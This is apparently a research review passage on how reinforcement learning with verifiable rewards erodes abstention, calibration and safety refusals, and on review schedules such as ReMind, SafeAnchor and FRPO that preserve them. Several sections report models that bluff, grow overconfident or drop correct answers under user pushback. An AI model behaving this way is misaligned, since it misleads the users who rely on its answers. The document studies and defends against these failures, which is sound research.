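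The unanswerable problems took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30% to 85%, so they taught a skill the model had never mastered rather than just maintaining its original behaviour. They also added a missing kind of example and rewarded abstention for the first time. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of missing practice from the effect of a reward that worked against abstention.

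A 1% share of abstention examples did little for any model, and the smallest model needed 30%. By contrast, Alssum and colleagues preserved refusals with stored examples equal to 1% of the new data. The methods differ, but the gap makes sense if abstention examples have to make up for drift and also outweigh a reward for guessing.

Accuracy mostly fell by a few points, though it fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on one set of 40 competition problems. Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware scores as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That may be too generous, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have looked just as good.

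### Reasoning models that doubt and answer anyway

AbstentionBench covers a wider range, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, and found the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training had concentrated on.

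Both reasoning models (s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) learned by imitating written traces rather than through RLVR, although this result is often taken as evidence against RLVR. A shortage of traces that end in "I don't know" could explain the drop without any reward for guessing. The benchmark's direct evidence on RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an open model with published checkpoints. Its abstention mostly improved during supervised and preference training, then fell during RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions.

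Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention on those had already dropped sharply during supervised training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such prompts. This drop is one of the better candidates for a decline caused by lack of practice, but they did not test this by adding more of the prompts and retraining.

The researchers also let s1.1 think for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse, depending on the dataset. The weights were the same throughout, so forgetting can't explain the declines. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning traces before giving a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. This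 resembles how some models recognise that a request is harmful but still answer it.

### Unanswerable problems look too hard

Difficulty filters can remove abstention examples as too hard rather than too easy. If a problem has no answer, no response can match the answer key, so its pass rate is zero.

Developers usually have good reasons for removing such problems. *LongZero* reports that questions its model always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same attribute. Training on a faulty answer key would reward the model for inventing whatever answer the key contains. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the developers of Mistral's reasoning model first kept only complete problems with checkable answers, then dropped those that remained unsolved. *P1-VL* (2026), a recipe for physics olympiad problems, repairs malformed questions so that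 they can be solved. Yet a user may well ask a question that lacks a needed number or comes with contradictory documents, and the honest response is to point out the defect.

Under a pure correctness reward, filtering out these problems does no direct harm, because guesses and abstentions all earn zero and give GRPO no signal. The filter becomes harmful once the developer rewards abstention. A model that abstains on 2% of attempts will give eight wrong answers in eight attempts 85% of the time, so the filter will discard most of the problems that could teach it to abstain. If the model later learns to abstain almost every time, the filter will discard most of the groups as too easy. An offline filter applied at the start would make most of the early removals permanent.

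A separate reward for unanswerable problems doesn't fully solve this. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable problem and 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. On answerable problems, it gives −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The model is therefore rewarded for admitting that a problem is unanswerable, but when it can't solve an answerable one, it still scores higher by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know.

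### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A model that is 98% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.38.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a version of this measure that counts only overconfident bins. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024. The model's average confidence, based on the probabilities it gave its own words, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though it became more accurate.

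The reward allows a policy to put all its probability on a single correct response but doesn't require it, because a policy that splits its probability between several correct responses earns just as much. Their argument that any policy that maximises the reward must settle on one response is therefore not quite right. This kind of certainty isn't a fault when the answer is correct, but it does harm when it spreads to problems that the model gets wrong.

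*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it used identical data to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in different ways. Supervised training produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. Since the data was the same, missing examples can't explain the difference. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also suggests that the training objective is responsible. Changing it prevented the decline in calibration in two mathematics models and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy.

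However, RLVR is only part of the cause. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. These were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruction-tuned models. In the one family where the researchers tested every stage, much of the increase came before RLVR. The chat format also accounted for some of the increase. Without it, the increase for Qwen3-8B fell from 10-fold to about 4-fold.

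Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking answers, because a model can overstate its confidence in all of them and still be more confident when it is right. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that reinforcement learning gave the most reliable whole-trace confidence signal for choosing among several answers to a mathematics problem. A developer who needs the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong has to correct the overconfidence, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that this takes explicit training because a correctness reward doesn't produce calibration.

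### Sycophancy mostly arrives earlier

If RLVR reduced honesty in general, models should also become more sycophantic during RLVR training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested this on the published checkpoints of three open models. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent for the two that went through RLVR. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

| Test | Olmo 3, SFT | Olmo 3, preference training | Olmo 3, RLVR | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, preference training | Tülu 3, RLVR |
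|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pushback | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattery in personal advice | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of SFT. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, in agreement with opinions during Olmo 3's RLVR stage. There is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers would make a model adopt someone's politics, so this increase could be drift. The reward could also have caused it if that stage included general chat, as it did for Olmo's reasoning model. RLVR barely changed Tülu 3's sycophancy, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that it reduced the same model's abstention. This difference fits an opposing reward better than a general decay of honesty, because rewarding correct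 answers encourages guessing but not flattery.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied pushback in more detail, using 13 checkpoints and multiple-choice questions. After a correct answer, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answer, but every post-trained model tested abandoned the correct answer more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, the supervised checkpoint did so most often and preference training reduced the rate, whereas in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

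Yang and colleagues found high rates of sycophancy in base models too, but they used written answers and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, so the two tests apply different kinds of pressure. In both studies, SFT models were already sycophantic. Their sycophancy looks more like a habit learned from training data than a safety behaviour that decayed from lack of practice.

Preference training can also add a reward that works against honesty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes some increases in sycophancy to preference signals that favour agreement. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning reduced sycophancy in final answers but could also hide it.

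### When the examples stay and the payoff changes

The best way to separate the effects of an opposing reward from those of missing practice is to keep the training problems fixed and change only the reward for each answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using a 3-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. If it didn't, the honest answer was to say so and list every conclusion that did, which a program could check. A valid list earned a reward of r. Claiming without a valid proof that the conclusion followed earned a smaller, guaranteed reward of b.

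The starting model was honest on 99% of these puzzles, but only 77% of its lists were valid, so honesty has the higher expected reward if 0.77 × r is greater than b. When r was 1.39 times b, honesty dipped and then recovered to at least 94%. When r was 1.04 times b, honesty fell to 3% or less. The puzzles remained in training in both cases, so keeping examples of an almost mastered behaviour did not protect it from a reward that favoured bluffing. After the collapse, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal states before training could still separate the two kinds of puzzle, so the model had not lost the distinction between them.

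In the same paper, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model to label programs as correct or buggy, and rewarded it for finding real bugs. In a single run, they removed all the correct programs from training, so the model had no practice with them. The share of correct programs it labelled correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps. In another run that kept the correct programs, the share was 79% after 100 steps, even though finding bugs earned a larger reward.

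This is closer to the worry about difficulty filters than any of the abstention studies, but the run removed a whole class of examples, including many that the model had not mastered and that could still have provided a training signal for GRPO.

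## How often do mastered examples need review?

A developer who keeps mastered examples in the pool must decide when to review them. Each review replaces a prompt that could have taught the model something new, but a long gap between reviews lets drift build up. Qin and colleagues studied this trade-off in most detail with ReMind, which brings mastered prompts back on a schedule. They tested it on mathematics and on questions about images and videos, so their results apply to refusals only by analogy. Researchers tested only two of the other methods discussed below on safety behaviour: SafeAnchor, which reviews safety examples when refusals fall, and FRPO, which trains a model to withstand later updates.

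### Retention and regression

Qin and colleagues compare the set of mastered prompts at one training step with the set at a later step:

- retention = prompts mastered at both steps ÷ prompts mastered at the earlier step
- regression = 1 − retention

Suppose a model has mastered 200 prompts at step 100, and 170 of them are still mastered at step 120. Retention is 85% and regression is 15%. If the model also masters 40 new prompts in that time, its total rises to 210, and a developer who tracks only the total will miss the 30 losses.

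Something like this seems to have happened in their ordinary GRPO run. Accuracy on validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept climbing, to about 190 of the roughly 500 it had ever solved. Part of that climb comes from the counting method, because a model that solves a problem one time in five will eventually solve it on some check, and the problem will then count as lost on most later checks. With ReMind, the model had solved about as many problems at some point, but only about 155 counted as lost. Luck affects both runs, so it is less likely to explain the difference between them.

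### Waiting 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps

The researchers tested the timing of reviews by starting several runs from one checkpoint. All the runs reviewed the same mastered prompts, either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. A prompt counted as retained only if the model answered it correctly in all 16 attempts.

When the delayed prompts returned, the model had retained fewer of them than the immediate-review model had at the same step, and the gap grew with the delay. In the run with a 20-step delay, retention was lower for most of that period and improved once the prompts returned.

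This is better evidence than a falling score in a single run. Both groups included prompts that looked mastered by luck, so the selection effect that complicates the MCPO results can't by itself produce a gap between them. But when the models were compared, one had trained on the prompts and the other hadn't. If that training raised the pass rate on some prompts from 95% to 99%, part of the gap would come from the first model's extra learning rather than the second's forgetting.

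If a late review fully restored refusals, a developer could let them drift for most of a run and repair them just before release. This would be risky with GRPO alone, because once the model stops refusing a prompt entirely, there are no safe rollouts to reinforce.

### How the review queue works

ReMind applies the idea to a full training run with batches of 256 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt:

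1. When the model answers a new prompt correctly in all eight rollouts, the software adds the prompt to the end of a queue with a probability of 25%.
2. At every fifth step, the software takes up to 25 prompts from the front of the queue and puts them in the batch in place of new ones.
3. The model writes eight new answers to each, which count towards the GRPO update like any others.
4. If all eight are correct, the prompt leaves the queue. If any is wrong, the prompt goes to the back.

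Reviews therefore make up about 2% of the training prompts. They don't increase the number of rollouts per step, and they accounted for 3% of the running time.

Prompts that passed a review had spent a median of 71 steps in the queue, well beyond the longest delay that the researchers tested in the delay experiment. About three quarters of newly mastered prompts never entered the queue, and in a single pass through the data those prompts do not come up again. If the review schedule works, it is probably because practice on some mastered prompts helps with similar ones.

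### What more review bought

Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, on problems that a smaller model had failed four times in a row. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

| Training | Share of prompts used for review | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 60.25 |
| ReMind | About 1% | 62.98 |
| ReMind | About 2% | 64.06 |
| ReMind | About 4% | 63.19 |
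| ReMind | About 10% | 62.83 |
| Random prompts seen before | About 2% | 62.92 |
| Random mastered prompts | About 2% | 62.40 |

Using 2% of prompts for review raised the average score by 3.8 points over GRPO, and larger shares did not raise it further. The researchers suggest that extra reviews displace new problems. Three repeats of the 2% run scored between 64.16 and 64.21, so the result was repeatable, but the researchers did not repeat the GRPO baseline or the runs with other shares. The repeats may also agree so closely by luck, because their separate averages for mathematics and for general tests varied more, by amounts that would normally put the spread of the overall score nearer 0.2 points. Even that spread would be much smaller than the gain over GRPO.

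Two passes through the data with GRPO gave a lower validation accuracy (0.497) than one pass with ReMind (0.539), so longer training did not replace review. Adding review to training that already used DAPO's difficulty filter raised the average score from 61.02 to 64.46.

The two random schedules in the table test whether reviewed prompts need to be mastered ones. Reviewing random prompts from earlier in the run produced 2.7 of the 3.8 points, and choosing only from mastered prompts did slightly worse. Unlike the random schedules, ReMind sent prompts back for another review when the model failed them. These results support revisiting old material and repairing failures, but not the idea that mastered examples are especially valuable.

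Correcting mistakes on individual problems also seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. In one log of 1,975 reviews, the model made at least one mistake in 434, and those reviews made up less than 0.4% of all the prompts in the run. The model trained with ReMind kept its answers more varied than the GRPO model did, so review may have helped by making training more stable overall.

### How much had really slipped?

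In another log, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) had a mix of right and wrong answers. This alone can't show that the model had forgotten anything, because a model with a stable pass rate of 97% would make at least one mistake in 22% of groups of eight answers. The comparison from a shared checkpoint is stronger evidence.

A more careful measurement used 64 attempts at each of 700 validation problems. The starting model solved 87 of them more than 90% of the time. Its average accuracy on those 87 was 98.1%, compared with 97.8% after GRPO and 98.1% after ReMind, so accuracy on the easiest problems hardly fell even without review. ReMind helped most on problems that the starting model solved between 30% and 70% of the time, where its accuracy was more than six points higher than GRPO's.

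The little direct evidence on safety suggests that refusals don't follow this pattern, under which a blunt request for pipe bomb instructions would be among the last prompts to need review. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama on harmless prompts alone, its refusals of plain requests weakened more than its refusals of jailbreaks. They used supervised training, which may explain the difference. The tolerable loss also differs, because a drop of 0.3 points is negligible in mathematics but could mean three more harmful answers per thousand requests.

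### Leaving the queue after one perfect review

ReMind stops tracking a prompt after a single review with eight correct answers. A prompt with a true pass rate of 95% passes such a review two times in three, so ReMind drops many prompts that the model still sometimes fails.

Qin and colleagues later retested prompts that had left training, with 16 attempts at each. Of the prompts that had left by step 200, the ReMind model failed at least one attempt on 11.5%, compared with 15.3% for a GRPO model at the same step. For prompts that had left by step 260, the figures were 12.3% and 16.4%. If every prompt had the same pass rate, the step-200 figures would correspond to 99.2% and 99.0% of attempts passing, so the absolute difference is small. The comparison also favours ReMind, because only its model had passed a review on every one of these prompts.

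Reviewing prompts again after they had passed did not help. With the total budget still at 2%, the average score was 63.78, slightly below the standard method's. The researchers suggest that the extra checks went mostly to stable prompts and delayed the repair of failing ones.

Changing the definition of mastery made a modest difference. Counting a prompt as mastered after six correct answers out of eight lowered the average to 63.57, while requiring 16 out of 16 raised it to 64.66. Using more rollouts per prompt could also improve the ordinary training, so the stricter definition may not explain all of the increase.

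For refusals, one perfect review is an even weaker test of mastery, because much rarer failures matter and the judge could miss a harmful answer. Qin and colleagues warn that reward errors matter more in ReMind than in methods that ignore mastery, because those errors affect which prompts get reviewed.

### Solved problems in production recipes

Two production recipes bring back solved problems, both in mathematics or code. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with DAPO's dynamic sampling. As the model solved more problems, filling a batch required sampling more prompts. In preliminary studies, deleting solved problems from the training data to avoid this extra sampling made the updates significantly less stable.

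The developers instead moved solved problems to an easy pool and sampled each prompt from that pool with a 10% probability. They report that this stabilised training and reduced wasted sampling, especially late in the run. They give no scores for the unstable runs, so it is unclear how serious the instability was or whether forgetting caused it. Deleting solved problems also leaves a smaller, harder set to train on repeatedly, which could cause instability by itself.

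The pool covers only part of the easy material. Before reinforcement learning began, *MiMo*'s developers removed the mathematics problems that an earlier version of the model solved more than 90% of the time, about half of the easy ones, so these never entered the pool. The recipe therefore protects skills the model masters during reinforcement learning, but not those it had already learned in supervised training, where models usually learn their simplest refusals.

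NVIDIA reviewed mastered problems less often when training its Nemotron-Cascade models. After each pass through the mathematics problems, it removed those the model had always solved or never solved, then gave each never-solved problem a 10% chance of returning and each always-solved one a 1% chance. The developers said they brought solved problems back to prevent forgetting. With this filtering, about 90% of the training examples provided a useful signal, and accuracy was steadier late in training.

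At 1% per pass, a solved problem has about a 10% chance of returning at least once in ten passes, so training spot-checks the easy set rather than reviewing every problem. That could be enough if the problems rely on shared skills. It might also be enough for blunt refusals, since one request for a weapon probably exercises much the same behaviour as another, but it would do little to preserve the behaviour on types of request that appear only a few times in the data. Neither recipe reports a comparison of different return rates, so neither 10% nor 1% has been shown to be the best rate.

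### Buffers that favour medium difficulty

Replay can also make mastered examples rarer. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stored prompts with pass rates between 25% and 75% and prioritised those closest to 50%, where GRPO gets the most signal. A stored prompt could return after ten steps and be reused up to 15 times. Reused prompts could fill three quarters of each batch.

A mastered refusal would never enter this buffer, and it would also come up less often in the rest of the batch. With 32 prompts per batch and about 13,000 in the dataset, an ordinary run covers the whole dataset in about 400 steps. If reused prompts fill 24 of the 32 places, one pass takes about 1,600 steps.

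Baroian and Berger point out that training only on medium-difficulty prompts does not penalise a model for getting worse at solved ones, and they keep new prompts in each batch partly for this reason. But with GRPO this safeguard works only after a failure appears in the rollouts.

Mathematics accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training at first, then levelled off at about the same score. Solved problems were not tracked separately, so the results neither confirm nor rule out forgetting.

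Baroian and Berger tested waiting times of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and found similar accuracy with all four. But the same model also did about as well when it trained repeatedly on just 32 problems as it did on the full 13,000. They concluded that the model would improve almost regardless of the data and treated the comparison of waiting times as invalid, so the test doesn't show how long the wait should be.

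### Reviewing when refusals fall

A developer can also wait to review mastered examples until a test shows that the model has got worse. SafeAnchor does this with safety examples as it trains a model on medicine, law and code in turn. After each subject, Guo and colleagues gave the model 200 harmful requests and measured how many it refused. If the refusal rate was less than 95% of its original value, they trained the model for 200 steps on a mixture of data from the current subject and 500 safety examples. They then tested it again and repeated this training once if the rate was still too low.

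The alarm went off in only three of 15 checks (three subjects in each of five runs), mostly after training on code. Adding the alarm raised the final safety score from 83.7 to 85.2 out of 100. Steering updates away from safety-critical directions had already raised the score from 43.6 to 82.4, so the full method's score is weak evidence for triggered review.

Changing the alarm's threshold made little clear difference. Tightening it to a 2% drop raised the safety score to 85.8 and lowered the average score on the three subjects from 61.4 to 60.9. Loosening it to 15% gave a safety score of 82.7, lower than with no alarm. A looser alarm is unlikely to be worse than none, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

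The repair was quick. A hundred steps of review recovered 1.9 points, and 200 steps recovered 2.7. Extending the review to 400 steps recovered only another 0.2 points and lowered the score on the subject the model was learning by 0.4 points.

Under this schedule, the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 81.6 over a longer sequence of five subjects, or about two points per subject. It fell to 50.9 with a constant 10% of safety data and to 24.9 with none, although the safety data in the constant mixture came from BeaverTails, which made models less safe in other experiments. One reason for the remaining decline may be that the alarm measures only refusals, so it can't trigger repairs to truthfulness or bias, which the safety score also includes.

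It can also miss moderate declines in the behaviour it does measure. Suppose a model starts by refusing 95% of harmful requests, so the alarm sounds below 90.25%. If the true rate falls to 92%, the model answers 8% of harmful requests instead of 5%, but a test with 200 requests will set off the alarm less than one time in five.

### Making safety need less review

Scheduled and triggered reviews both require control over later training. A company that releases a model's weights loses that control, because its customers can fine-tune the model themselves. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* proposes preparing the model in advance with a method called fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO).

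FRPO assumes that later training will move the model's output probabilities by no more than a certain distance, measured by KL divergence. It looks for a model whose reward stays as high as possible after the worst change within that distance. The mathematics reduces this to replacing the average reward for each prompt with:

- robust reward = −λ × ln(average of e^(−reward ÷ λ))

A small λ gives more weight to the worst rollouts. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are safe and earn 1, and the eighth is harmful and earns 0. The average reward is 0.875. The robust reward is 0.84 with λ = 2 but only 0.41 with λ = 0.2, so the smaller λ creates a much stronger incentive to eliminate the last failure.

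If all eight rollouts earn 1, however, the robust reward is also 1, so mastered examples have zero advantage under FRPO, just as they do under GRPO. FRPO does train harder on nearly mastered examples, which may make refusals less likely to degrade when training moves on to something else.

To test FRPO on safety, the researchers trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with FRPO and with GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or grade-school mathematics, with no attempt to protect their refusals. The FRPO models kept refusing more harmful requests than the GRPO models. The gap was wider for Mistral, where mathematics training still eroded the FRPO version's refusals, but more slowly. The FRPO version of Mistral still learned the new task, scoring 56.2 on the mathematics test after fine-tuning, compared with 55.5 for the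 GRPO version.

The same method helped preserve mathematics skill. Models trained with GRPO and FRPO both scored 73.0 on a 500-problem test. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model scored 42.3 on the same test and the best of seven FRPO models, each trained with a different setting of λ, scored 64.5. The other six scored at least 44.5. The GRPO model and the best FRPO model had nearly equal scores on code.

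FRPO therefore slows the loss and could lengthen the safe interval between reviews. But it protects a model only within the distance the developer planned for, and a long enough run on other tasks could carry the model beyond that.

The experiments suggest that a developer could time safety reviews better by scheduling one each time the model's output probabilities have moved by a set amount, instead of counting steps. In the paper, safety-trained models of several sizes were fine-tuned with different learning rates, and their safety rewards fell as their output probabilities moved further from where they started. Larger models lost less at the same distance. Forty steps at a high learning rate can move a model further than hundreds at a low one. No one appears to have tested a distance-based schedule on refusals.

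### What a safety schedule would also need

A review schedule for mathematics only has to guard against wrong answers, but one for safety has to guard against both complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Reviewing only harmful prompts can make over-refusal worse, and SafeAnchor's alarm would not detect it, because a model that refuses everything would never trigger the alarm. SafeAnchor's 500 review examples and FRPO's training set both include harmless prompts, but ordinary harmless prompts may not be enough. The review set and the test that triggers a review would both need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and over-refusal would need a separate alarm.

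A ReMind-style queue would also need a different definition of mastery for harmless prompts, because eight rollouts rarely all get full marks for helpfulness. The queue could treat a harmless prompt as mastered when the model answers it without refusing in all eight rollouts.

Reviews that pick prompts at random can miss a rare harm for many steps. Suppose the queue holds 1,000 mastered safety prompts, five of which are about contaminating a water supply, and each review picks 25 prompts at random. The chance that a review includes any of the five is about 12%. With a review every five steps, the model would go 42 steps on average between such prompts. Choosing one prompt from each of 25 categories of harm would cover the topic in every review without adding any prompts.

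Coverage alone would not reveal a small decline in refusals. If a model has begun to comply with 1% of requests in a category, a developer needs about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer could collect them by pooling responses to many prompts from the category instead of checking whether each group of eight is perfect. For 25 categories, this means 7,500 responses, about as many as the model writes in four training steps of the ReMind run. Doing this every 100 steps would add about 4% to the number of rollouts, and probably less to the computing time, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a solution to a mathematics problem. Testing an equal number of harmless look-alikes would double the number of responses.

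A GRPO review corrects a refusal only after the model has failed to refuse. A developer could therefore also run supervised replay or logit distillation on a small, steady supply of maintenance examples, and reserve the larger tests for checking that this training works.
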